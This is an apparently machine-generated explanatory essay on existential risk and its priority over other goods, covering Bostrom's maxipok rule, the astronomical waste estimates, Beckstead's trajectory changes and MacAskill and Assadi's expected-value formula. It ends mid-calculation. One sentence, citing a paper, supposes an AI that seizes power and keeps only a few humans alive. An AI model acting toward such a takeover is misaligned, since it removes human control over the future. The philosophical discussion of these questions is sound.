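# Existential-Risk Reduction as a Priority Rule and Its Conflict with Other Goods

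## Existential risk and what it means to give it priority

An existential risk is a risk of existential catastrophe, an event that ends Earth-originating intelligent life early or permanently and drastically destroys its potential for a good future. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence are common candidates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in 2002, along with a rule he called maxipok, under which people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the chance that no existential catastrophe happens. Some philosophers now hold that anyone trying to do the most good, without favouring their own country, friends or generation, should work on existential risk first.

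Critics object to prioritizing existential-risk reduction for several reasons. Some care more about how good the future will be if humanity survives. Others would weigh existential risk by its threat to people alive today. Still others think that poverty, injustice and suffering matter in their own right, whatever happens in the far future. These positions are hard to compare without first settling what counts as an existential catastrophe and how much priority advocates want to give to preventing one.

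### Extinction, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the definition so that the extinction must be premature and the lost potential must be for desirable development. The first change excludes the extinction that will come whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that such an end is not a catastrophe in any sense relevant to a decision. The word "desirable" makes the concept partly a moral one.

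Human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. It is not sufficient because "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes whatever our descendants become. If people modified themselves until biologists would class them as a new species, Homo sapiens would be gone, but this need not be a catastrophe. Extinction is not necessary because people could survive with their prospects gone. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes an AI that takes power and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps some humans alive, much as humans now conserve giant pandas. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, prevents all rebellion by mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and nobody survives. Most of the damage is done when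 the regime takes hold, thousands of years before the extinction.

A global catastrophe is existential if humanity never recovers from it. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković put the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review of their book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom describes a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, as extremely horrible but "endurable", in the sense that humanity could recover. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that nobody understands human society well enough to tell in advance which global catastrophes would be existential. The objection is reasonable, since a nuclear war that killed half of humanity could be existential or not, depending on what the survivors managed to rebuild over the following centuries.

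American law defines the terms differently. In an act of December 2022, now part of the U.S. Code, Congress limited "existential risk" to outcomes that would result in human extinction and used "global catastrophic risk" for events that would significantly harm civilisation or set it back worldwide. A permanent world dictatorship is therefore an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but not under the American one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise people to say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction, because everyone understands that term.

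### Scope, severity and probability

Bostrom describes the seriousness of a risk by its scope, severity and probability. Scope is the size of the population at risk, which can range from one person to a region, everyone now alive, or almost all future generations. Severity is how badly the harm affects them, and can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. A crushing harm causes death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life, as a life sentence in prison does to one person or a genocide does to a whole people. Existential risks are those whose harm would be crushing and would reach almost all future generations.

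A risk is existential because of its scope and severity, while its probability determines how much it should worry anyone. Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the confidence that a reasonable observer should have, on present evidence, that the harm will occur. Someone who cannot tell whether a cave holds a hungry lion therefore takes a risk by entering, even if the cave is empty. The first atomic bomb test carried an existential risk in this sense because some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have.

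### Four classes of catastrophe, and where values come in

Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes by their relation to "technological maturity", a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. He again uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. The examples below follow his two papers.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
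| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | A terrorist releases an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before symptoms appear, then kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Civilisation collapses, and the survivors cannot rebuild it because the easily mined coal, oil and minerals are gone |
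| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value and that nobody can put right | Machines without consciousness replace people, leaving great wealth and nobody to enjoy it |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, then loses them for good | A hostile extraterrestrial civilisation conquers ours |

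A full description of events would be enough to tell whether humanity had died out or stopped short of technological maturity. Judging whether a mature civilisation is dismally flawed, or whether a later change has ruined it, also requires a view about what makes a future good. For example, a future might be full of very happy minds that have no freedom and no attachments to each other. Someone who thinks happiness is all that matters may call this a triumph, while someone who values freedom and love may call it a flawed realisation. Both could follow maxipok faithfully, even as one works to bring about the future the other is trying to prevent.

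In the 2002 paper, Bostrom leaves open whether part of what makes an advanced future desirable is that people now alive get to share in it. If it is, a smooth transition to that future eighty years from now would itself be an existential catastrophe, because almost everyone now living would have died before it came (he sets aside breakthroughs in life extension and the freezing of bodies). If it isn't, the eighty-year delay would be harmless.

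Cremer and Kemp argue that value judgements enter Bostrom's account earlier than he allows. Under his classification, a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress counts as permanent stagnation, and so as an existential catastrophe, like extinction in a nuclear war. They think many people would find it odd to list the two together. Bostrom is right that one can identify stagnation without making a moral judgement, but listing it as something to prevent already expresses one. He partly concedes this when he says that an existential catastrophe is not, by definition, bad all things considered.

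### Whose lives count, and how to count chances

How bad an existential catastrophe would be depends on the theory of value, even in the plainest case, extinction. Total utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the greatest sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives. Two equally good lives count for twice as much as one, and it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. A couple whose child lives happily have made the world better by the whole of that life's well-being, other things being equal. The loss from extinction therefore includes the lives it cuts short and every good life that would have followed. Greaves calls the theory of value within this view "totalism". It is a theory of how good outcomes are, and it leaves open what anyone must do about them.

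Person-affecting views tie the badness of an outcome to the people for whom it is bad. The version relevant here holds that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so failing to create happy people is no loss. A couple who decide against having a child have not made anything worse, because there is nobody for whom the decision is worse. Extinction is still terrible for the people it kills, but on this view the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss. Greaves notes that it is therefore unclear how bad extinction is on such views, although people who doubt that extinction is enormously bad may well count a permanent, technologically enforced dictatorship as an existential catastrophe.

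Expected value is a way of comparing actions whose results are uncertain. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a clinic is certain to save 3 lives, while a laboratory inspection has a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing an outbreak that would kill 10,000 people. If each life saved counts as one unit, the clinic has an expected value of 3 and the inspection 10. Someone who maximises expected value pays for the inspection, knowing that it will almost certainly make no difference. The calculation is no more reliable than the probabilities used in it, and for events without precedent those are largely matters of judgement.

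The same idea helps with a gap in Bostrom's definition, which leaves unclear whether a world dictatorship has *permanently* destroyed humanity's potential if there is a slight chance of escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose defining an existential catastrophe instead as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and life under the regime is worth 0. If humanity was sure of freedom before the takeover and has a 1% chance of regaining it afterwards, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1. That makes it a catastrophe even if people later escape. Greaves favours a refined version of this definition. She accepts that "a large fraction" is vague, and thinks 90% is a possible threshold and 50% is also reasonable.

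### Maxipok and maximin

Bostrom's maxipok rule tells people to make an "OK outcome" as likely as they can. A future counts as OK if no existential catastrophe happens in it. The chance of an OK outcome is therefore one minus the probability of existential catastrophe, so following maxipok is equivalent to minimising existential risk. This risk is measured over the whole future, so delaying an inevitable catastrophe from this century to the next does not raise the probability of an OK outcome.

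Even a future with a conventional world war, or another three centuries of mass poverty, counts as "OK" if humanity's long-term potential survives. Maxipok does not rank OK outcomes against each other. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom calls it "a kind of satisficing rule", which is a rule for finding a good enough result rather than the best one.

The name is a play on maximin, an older rule for choosing under uncertainty: pick the action whose worst possible result is the least bad. That may sound like the natural rule for anyone worried about the end of the world. Bostrom rejects it because nobody can bring existential risk down to zero. At any moment, for all anyone knows, a collapse of the physical vacuum that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach the Earth and destroy it. So the worst case for every action is imminent extinction, and maximin can tell actions apart only by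 how much good they do before the end arrives. It would advise everyone to start partying as if there were no tomorrow. Maxipok looks at how probable the disaster is, so it can favour an action that makes extinction less likely even though extinction remains possible. (Economists also use "maximin" for John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off class as well off as possible. Bostrom's objection does not touch that.)

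### Four strengths of priority

"Existential risk should come first" can mean several things, and they lead to different budgets. Suppose a small foundation has $100,000 to give away in ten equal grants. One applicant is a biosecurity group that makes an extinction-level pandemic slightly less likely, and the other is a clinic that treats children for malaria. The biosecurity group would fund its most useful work first, so each additional grant to it would do less good than the one before.

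Under strict priority, any reduction in existential risk outweighs any amount of any other good. Philosophers call this lexical priority because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. The biosecurity group gets all ten grants as long as the tenth lowers the risk at all, however many sick children the clinic could help instead. The clinic would matter only in choosing between two budgets that left the risk exactly equal.

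Giving existential risk overwhelming weight in a sum is less absolute than giving it strict priority. The trustees put both goods on one scale and give existential risk a very large weight. If each clinic grant scores 1 point, the first biosecurity grant scores 100, and each further biosecurity grant scores half as much as the one before, then the seventh scores about 1.6 and the eighth about 0.8. The biosecurity group therefore gets $70,000 and the clinic $30,000. With a heavier weight, the group would get everything, as it does under strict priority, but in a weighted sum some number of treated children always outweighs a small enough reduction in risk.

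Giving existential-risk reduction first call on the next dollar means only that the next dollar would do more good there than elsewhere. Suppose trustees have promised nine grants to a clinic and have $10,000 left. They give it to a biosecurity group because, at present, one more grant does more good there, even if only slightly, and they leave the other nine grants unchanged. If another donor then funds the group's most useful work, the next $10,000 may well go to the clinic. This kind of priority doesn't determine what share of all charity, or of a government's budget, should go to existential risk.

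A rule of thumb that can be overridden is a way of making decisions, and it is compatible with almost any view about how much the two goods are worth. The trustees start by favouring the biosecurity group, which saves them from working out the value of everything each time. They make an exception when they have a particular reason to. For instance, the clinic might be about to close without $20,000, or the group might be planning to publish research that would help someone build a weapon.

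Bostrom's wording supports more than one of these. He says that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, which sounds like overwhelming weight. He bases this on the number of lives the future could hold. But he also says that maxipok is at best a rule of thumb, since there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. His earlier essay "Astronomical Waste" takes a stricter position. In a passage quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, he writes that for a certain kind of utilitarian, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Philosophers still dispute how strictly to take him.

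## The case for minimising existential risk first

The case usually starts from a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit made at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the 99% war and extinction was "very much greater".

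With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion and extinction only 80 million more, so anyone who counts only the dead will agree with the majority. Parfit also counted the history that extinction would prevent. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If civilisation's whole possible history were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. Bostrom quotes this passage in his 2013 paper and adds that past disasters give little idea of the size of the loss. The Spanish flu, the world wars and the Holocaust barely show on a graph of world population over the last century.

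Parfit's comparison depends on the surviving 1% being able to rebuild. If they can't, the 99% war is an existential catastrophe too, and most of the difference disappears. Parfit was also comparing only outcomes, not how likely extinction is or whether anyone can do much about it. In 2011 he wrote that avoiding the end of human history now matters most. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Beckstead takes this to mean that existential risk is probably one of the most important issues in the world, which is a weaker claim than Bostrom's.

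### Why safety beats speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates how much humanity loses by not having settled space yet. Most of the energy from stars goes unused, and an advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives. Each year of delay therefore means fewer such lives.

His estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). He assumes that computers built with advanced nanotechnology and powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so one star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds at a time and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each life lasts a century, a century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay means roughly 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds up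 to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a mind, he repeats the calculation with ten billion biological humans around an average star. The loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

On these figures, an invention that brought space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. A utilitarian might conclude that she should devote herself to speeding up technology. Bostrom thinks she should work on safety instead, because a delay loses a small part of the future while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than decades.

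He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He does not show his working, but the figure is easy to recover. Suppose that a settled supercluster would produce v units of value a year for T years, and that humanity has a probability P of getting that far. The expected value of the future is then PvT. A delay of D years costs PvD, while one more percentage point of probability adds 0.01vT. The cost and the gain are equal when

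D = 0.01T / P

If T is a billion years, D is at least 10 million years, since P cannot be more than 1. Galaxies last for several billion years, so "over 10 million" years is a cautious figure.

The yearly value, v, no longer appears in the equation, so someone who finds 10²⁹ lives a second implausible can still accept that safety matters more than speed, as long as the future could be very long. If humanity is otherwise likely to succeed, a year's delay loses about as much value as a one-in-a-billion increase in risk. Someone who could cut the risk by one in a million should therefore accept a delay of up to about a thousand years. Bostrom exaggerates only slightly when he says that even the slightest effect on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its date.

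All this assumes that it is good to create happy people. In the same essay, Bostrom argues that speed matters much more for utilitarians who care mainly about people already alive, since those people could die waiting.

### The figures in Bostrom's 2013 paper

Ten years later, Bostrom compared existential-risk reduction with saving lives. His most conservative estimate leaves out space settlement and simulated minds. If a billion people can live on Earth at any time, for a billion years, the future holds 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. A millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸. Cutting existential risk by that much is therefore worth

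10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives

in expectation. That is a hundred million lives, for a change in probability far too small for anyone to observe.

Bostrom then repeats the calculation for a civilisation of minds running on computers throughout the reachable universe, which could contain at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He supposes that this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, which reduces the expected number of lives to 10⁵⁰. Cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then be worth 10³⁰ lives in expectation. The paper, however, gives the benefit as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, which is 10²⁰ lives. This looks like a slip, and it understates the benefit implied by his inputs by a factor of ten billion. It doesn't weaken his argument, because 10²⁰ lives is still more than ten billion times the present population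 of the world.

The Earth-only figure is more persuasive because it does not depend on unproven technology. But it assumes that humanity would last the full billion years if it avoided the catastrophe. Critics dispute this assumption and the reliance on tiny probabilities.

In his thesis, Beckstead gives humanity at least a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of surviving for 100 trillion, which makes its expected future 10 billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million then adds 10,000 years, or a hundred centuries, in expectation. He compares this with a worldwide success that makes the present century go twice as well as it otherwise would. That success is worth one extra century, so the cut in risk is a hundred times better.

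Nearly all of this comes from the 1-in-10,000 chance of lasting 100 trillion years. If we counted only the 1% chance of lasting a billion years, the same cut in risk would add ten years, and doubling the value of the present century would be ten times better. Beckstead's comparison therefore depends heavily on guesses about the very far future. His claim that humanity can reduce the risk by one in a million is better supported. Governments have already cut their nuclear arsenals, set up systems to detect disease outbreaks, and tracked most of the large asteroids near the Earth.

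### From huge stakes to first priority

An enormous future does not by itself show that existential risk should come first. Beckstead's *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013) breaks Bostrom's reasoning into six steps, which go roughly like this:

1. Humanity can expect to have an astronomically large influence in the future.
2. If so, the future has astronomically large expected value.
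3. If so, maximising humanity's long-term potential is what matters most.
4. Some things people can do would reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount.
5. If long-term potential matters most and people can reduce existential risk by that much, the best action depends mainly on the effect on existential risk.
6. So the best action depends mainly on the effect on existential risk.

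The large numbers in Bostrom's papers support only the first two steps. Step 3 is the claim that a value this large outweighs everything else, and step 5 is the claim that the way to protect it is to reduce existential risk. Someone could accept every number and still reject either claim.

Beckstead's thesis sets out the assumptions needed to conclude that a long future is overwhelmingly important. One is that a period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one, which strict person-affecting views deny. Another is that the value of a period does not depend on when it occurs. In an example Beckstead borrows from Parfit, someone buries broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it, either 10 years later or 110. If we discount the future by 5% a year, the earlier injury counts as over a hundred times worse, even though the two injuries are alike.

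The value of one period must also be independent of what happens in others. Suppose world leaders have decided to build a system to deflect asteroids, mainly for the sake of future generations. They then learn that life on Earth came from another civilisation, now out of reach, whose many members had wonderful lives. It would be strange for them to decide that the system matters less because the universe has already contained so much good. The thesis also assumes that a chance of a good outcome is worth its expected value, however small the chance. This is the least secure assumption, and Beckstead spends two later chapters on the paradoxes it leads to.

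Beckstead accepts that the long-term future matters most but rejects step 5. Bostrom's arguments compare existential-risk reduction with faster progress and immediate benefits, but there may be other ways to make the long-term future better, such as a lasting improvement in social norms. Preventing extinction would do more good than making the future one millionth better, but it could also be far harder, so the most serious problem isn't always the best one to work on.

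Defenders of the rule can reply that focusing on existential risk has practical advantages, some of which Beckstead himself lists. The threats are real, and people can work to prevent extinction without knowing much about the far future. Defenders also don't need to claim that nothing else affects the long-term future. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which argues against maxipok, states the rule in a weaker form. In the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that does close to the most good possible overall must also do close to the most good possible through its effect on existential risk. If that is true, people who attend only to existential risk won't miss a much better option.

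### Reasons that do not depend on utilitarianism

The calculations above assume that the value of good lives adds up. Bostrom also offers reasons for people who reject this assumption, including one from the philosopher Robert Adams. Adams argued in 1989 that ethics should treat the future of humanity as a vast shared project, which includes the search for a more just society, the growth of knowledge, artistic traditions, and the hopes people have for their grandchildren. He thinks we owe this project some loyalty. An existential catastrophe would end or drastically reduce it, so people who feel this loyalty have a strong reason to prevent one. That reason would hold even if only a few billion people were still to come.

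Other reasons concern the past. Earlier generations built up languages, sciences and institutions, and Bostrom suggests that we may have a duty to preserve this inheritance and pass it on. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord likewise describes an existential catastrophe as a betrayal of our past in *Existential risk*, a chapter of his book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord also asks what virtues a civilisation should have. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he recommended asking what a wiser humanity would do if it considered all the generations before and after us. He thinks that from this perspective, risking humanity's whole potential for a fleeting gain would look rash.

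Uncertainty about values provides a further reason. People may be badly wrong about what makes a future good, and may be unable to imagine the best ones. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie offering humanity any future it wished for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that seemed ideal but was dismally flawed. He concludes that it is valuable to keep options open until people have better judgement, more ability to cooperate and greater technological powers, without corrupting their values on the way. Extinction closes every option, so this argument supports preventing it without requiring anyone to settle now what makes a future good. But it relies on later generations using their options wisely.

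*Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, an 80,000 Hours interview, states in its introduction that working for a good long-term future is probably the best way to improve the world, whether one's ethics rests on consequences, rules, virtues or common sense. The reasons above support only the weaker conclusion that many people with different moral views should want to prevent an existential catastrophe. They don't show that all those people should put it first, because loyalty to a project or to one's ancestors has no numerical value that could outweigh every other duty, and the project Adams describes also includes a more just society.

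Bostrom accepts that the degree of priority may vary a lot between moral theories. He cites the philosopher James Lenman, who argues that it makes little difference when humanity dies out, so long as it isn't too soon. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) is a more ambitious attempt to do without utilitarianism. It covers effects on the far future in general, including existential risk. It does not assume that only consequences matter, and it argues separately for one claim about which options are best and another about what people ought to do.

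### Why markets and governments do too little

Governments and companies do not spend heavily on reducing existential risk, however strong the case for it may be. Bostrom explains this by describing existential safety as a global public good. People can enjoy a public good, such as street lighting, without paying for it and without leaving less for others. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because whoever pays for them receives only a small part of the benefit.

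Suppose a system for detecting new diseases would cost $10 billion and be worth $500 billion to the people now alive. A country with 1% of the world's population would get about $5 billion of that. Building the system alone would cost the country more than it gained, although the world would gain fifty times the cost. If each country waits for another to act, nobody builds it.

A world government would solve this problem for people now alive, but most of the benefit of existential safety goes to people who do not exist yet. Bostrom imagines that they would gladly pay the present generation astronomical sums for a little more safety if there were a way to make the trade. They also cannot vote, and Ord told Fitch that governments make almost no attempt to represent them. He suggested reserving seats for their representatives in bodies such as the US Senate or the House of Lords.

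Existential catastrophes also leave nobody to learn from them. Societies often improve safety rules after an accident, when the damage is plain and voters demand change. Ord points out that people will have to find the political will to reduce existential risks without such an example, and estimate the probabilities without repeated trials.

This part of the argument does not rely on large numbers of future people, since the disease-detection system is worth building for the present generation alone. The same reasoning also explains why low spending is weak evidence that existential risk is unimportant. If few others are working on a problem, some of the most useful work probably remains to be done, which strengthens the case for giving it the next dollar. But underspending alone doesn't show how much more people should spend. Work on some existential risks is also harder to fund than work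 on others. Bostrom notes that any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence by itself, whereas an agreement to give up a dangerous technology might fail if a single state refuses to join.

### What happens to ordinary good works

Someone who follows the rule can still value curing blindness or feeding the hungry, but mainly for the effect on existential risk. Bostrom thinks that even if an action saved a billion lives, its indirect effect on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. If the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, a billion lives are worth the same as a one-in-ten-million change in existential risk. A billion extra people would very likely change the risk by more than that through their effects on politics, technology and the environment.

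It is much harder to know whether the effect would be good. Beckstead illustrates this with a rough calculation about speeding up development, which he thinks many ordinary good works do. Suppose that over the next century there is a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that this kills everyone. If humanity passed through the period in 99 years instead of 100, the chance of war might fall by a hundredth of its original value, which would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million. Beckstead assumes an expected future of 10 billion years, so this reduction would add an expected hundred years of civilisation, far more than the single year saved. He admits that someone else could produce an equally plausible calculation in which faster development shortens the expected future by a hundred years,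 and concludes only that the effects are unlikely to cancel out.

A good cause can therefore rise or fall in importance for reasons unrelated to the people or animals it helps. Beckstead had considered the suffering of animals on factory farms extremely important, but came to rank it much lower relative to other causes because he believed reducing it would hardly affect the far future. He also suggests that saving lives in rich countries may have larger indirect effects than saving lives in poor ones. Many people will see this as a reason to doubt the argument, but anyone committed to the rule has to treat it as an empirical question.

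The rule does not automatically exclude helping the poor. In an emailed reply that Beckstead published with his essay, Bostrom said that maxipok does not settle whether direct or indirect methods reduce existential risk best. A foundation following it could fund schools if it had good evidence that better education would reduce the risk more than a biosecurity laboratory would, but not simply because children deserve to learn.

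### Bostrom's limits on the rule

Bostrom calls maxipok only a rule of thumb. He recommends it because impersonal concern for humanity is scarce, and people should not waste it on projects that feel good and achieve little. He also acknowledges that theories that add up value have unsolved problems with infinite values and with very small probabilities. The problem with small probabilities applies directly to a calculation that uses a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

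Bostrom does not think that preventing an existential catastrophe is always right, since one catastrophe could prevent another that was otherwise certain to happen and would have been worse. Governments could also use speculative dangers to justify military aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and Bostrom warns that this might easily increase existential risk. Anyone who applies the rule must therefore consider how institutions would behave once they adopted it.

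Bostrom makes his most important qualification in the reply to Beckstead, where he says the concept of existential risk is most useful if nearly all likely futures are either very good or very bad. In that case, making an OK outcome more likely is most of what anyone can do for the long term. If futures of every quality in between are about equally plausible, people need "a more complicated calculation". Bostrom thinks many reasonably good civilisations might eventually approach the best possible path, which would make the simple rule a good guide. But he grants that some things people can influence now, including the world's values and its ability to coordinate, might make the long-term outcome better or worse by degrees.

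## The case for also improving the futures in which humanity survives

Bostrom's numbers are a reason to raise the expected value of the long-term future, and preventing an existential catastrophe is only one way to do that. Another is to improve the futures in which no catastrophe happens. Someone can therefore accept strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future, and still reject maxipok.

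### Beckstead's proposal and Bostrom's reply

Beckstead sorts the benefits of good actions into three kinds. If a doctor saves a child's life, the benefit to the child is what he calls a proximate benefit. The child may also grow up to help her country's economy develop slightly faster, which is a benefit from speeding up development. The third kind comes from changing the world's "development trajectory", a rough summary of how the future unfolds, including how rich and happy people are at each point and what technology they have. Changing the trajectory makes different things happen, rather than the same things sooner.

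If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so he mainly made it arrive sooner. By contrast, the men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written something else, and it is now hard to amend. Beckstead doubts that the far future will inherit many present institutions exactly as they are, but he thinks some of its norms, values and political systems may depend on what people do now. We can usually leave a future problem to the people who will face it, but not if their values have changed so much that they no longer see a problem, or if a bad standard has become too expensive to replace.

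Beckstead counts preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change. More recent writers separate the two, and from here on "trajectory change" means a lasting change in how good the future is that doesn't come from preventing such a catastrophe.

He amends the last three steps of Bostrom's argument by replacing existential risk with the development trajectory. In his version, some things people can do would change the trajectory by more than a ridiculously small amount, so which action is best depends mainly on its expected effect on the trajectory. Since his trajectory changes include existential catastrophes, anyone who accepts Bostrom's conclusion can accept this one too. His conclusion could also be true when Bostrom's is false, for instance if better political institutions turned out to do more for the far future than asteroid defences.

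Bostrom replied that anyone can make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it, until it says something like "do what is best" and has achieved "perfect sterility". He also pointed out that becoming permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state already counts as an existential catastrophe under his definition, so his concept covers many of the changes Beckstead had in mind.

Bostrom is right that a safer principle can be less useful, but Beckstead's still ranks effects on the trajectory above proximate benefits and faster development, and it changes which projects look promising. People can list the largest existential risks and look for ways to reduce each one, but smaller trajectory changes are too numerous, and their importance too hard to predict, for that approach to work. Nobody could have foreseen the lasting effects of Jesus's life, for example. Beckstead concludes that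 the best way to improve the trajectory may be to make broad improvements in areas like education, science and politics. He admits that this relies on guesses about how ordinary good works affect the far future, just as targeted work on a specific risk often relies on a speculative plan with many steps.

### Two ways an action can improve the future

William MacAskill, a moral philosopher, and Guive Assadi take up Beckstead's objection in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They compare each action with a baseline in which the person wastes the time or money instead. An action can improve on the baseline by making an existential catastrophe less likely, or by making the future better if there isn't one:

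ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

Here x is the action and b is the baseline. ΔEV is the action's overall impact, or how much it raises expected value. P is the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs, and K is the expected value of the future if none occurs. The letter after each shows whether it applies to the action or the baseline.

The formula comes from rearranging ordinary expected values. If a future with an existential catastrophe is worth zero, the action has an expected value of PxKx and the baseline has an expected value of PbKb. Subtracting the baseline's value from the action's, then adding and subtracting PxKb, gives the two terms above. MacAskill and Assadi call the first term, (Px − Pb)Kb, the action's existential impact and the second, Px(Kx − Kb), its trajectory impact. Someone who follows maxipok considers only the existential impact.

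An imaginary case called Strong World Government shows how this can go wrong. Small terrorist groups can kill everyone on Earth with advanced bioweapons, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

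The table applies the formula to this case, leaving out all other existential risks and setting the value of a future without the world government at 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Px | Probability of no existential catastrophe with the world government | 1 |
| Pb | Probability of no existential catastrophe without it | 0.99 |
| Kx | Expected value of the future with the world government, if no catastrophe occurs | 0.95 |
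| Kb | Expected value of the future without it, if no catastrophe occurs | 1 |

The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The overall impact is

0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

so the world government lowers the expected value of the future, although it is what maxipok requires. A permanent loss of 5% is not drastic, so a future under the world government still counts as an OK outcome.

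The verdict depends on the size of the risk and how long it would last. If the world government removed a risk of r instead of 1%, its overall impact would be r − 0.05. The two options would be equally good at a risk of 5%, and the world government would be better above that. If terrorists would otherwise pose a new 1% risk every century, and the government removed it permanently, the combined risk removed would reach about 5.9% after six centuries. Forming the government would then be better, as long as nearly all the value of the future lies after those six centuries.

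Real governments would also have to estimate the 5%. They might learn something about the bioweapons from intelligence reports and laboratory work, but they would have very little evidence about how a loss of diversity affects the value of civilisation over millions of years. Someone who looked only at existential risk would treat that loss as zero, and the lack of evidence doesn't justify doing so.

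One imaginary case cannot show that trajectory impact matters much in practice. Real actions will have little trajectory impact if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or very good, or if smaller changes fade with time. MacAskill and Assadi reject both ideas.

### How much room there is for improvement

The case for trajectory changes is stronger if humanity is likely to survive but unlikely to make good use of its chances. MacAskill made this argument in a series of essays for Forethought, a research organisation. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* uses "Surviving" for avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and "Flourishing" for improving the future that humanity gets if it avoids them. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell, treats the value of the future as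 roughly the product of the two:

value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the probability that humanity survives this century, and F is the expected value of the future if it does, as a share of the best it could feasibly achieve. MacAskill and Trammell use an illustrative S of 80% and F of 10%. Raising F by one percentage point adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 to the future's overall expected value, while raising S by one point adds only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, an eighth as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating all risk of not surviving the century.

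MacAskill (2025) says in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a post introducing the series, that the problem of not flourishing is 36 times larger in scale than the problem of not surviving. This figure compares cutting each shortfall by 1%, not by one percentage point. F is 90 points below its maximum and S is 20 points below, so 1% of F's shortfall is 4.5 times as large as 1% of S's, and each point of F is worth eight times as much as a point of S. The figure is useful for comparing effort only if cutting each shortfall by 1% would be about equally hard. MacAskill also says that the argument fails for people who think a catastrophe is very likely. With S at 20% and F at 50%, for instance, a point of S would be worth two and a half times as much as a point of F.

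A blogger who works for Forethought offers a similar model. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, supposes that there is a 10% chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 10% chance of a near-best future. All other surviving futures are worth 1% as much as a near-best one. If a near-best future is worth 1, the expected value of survival is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

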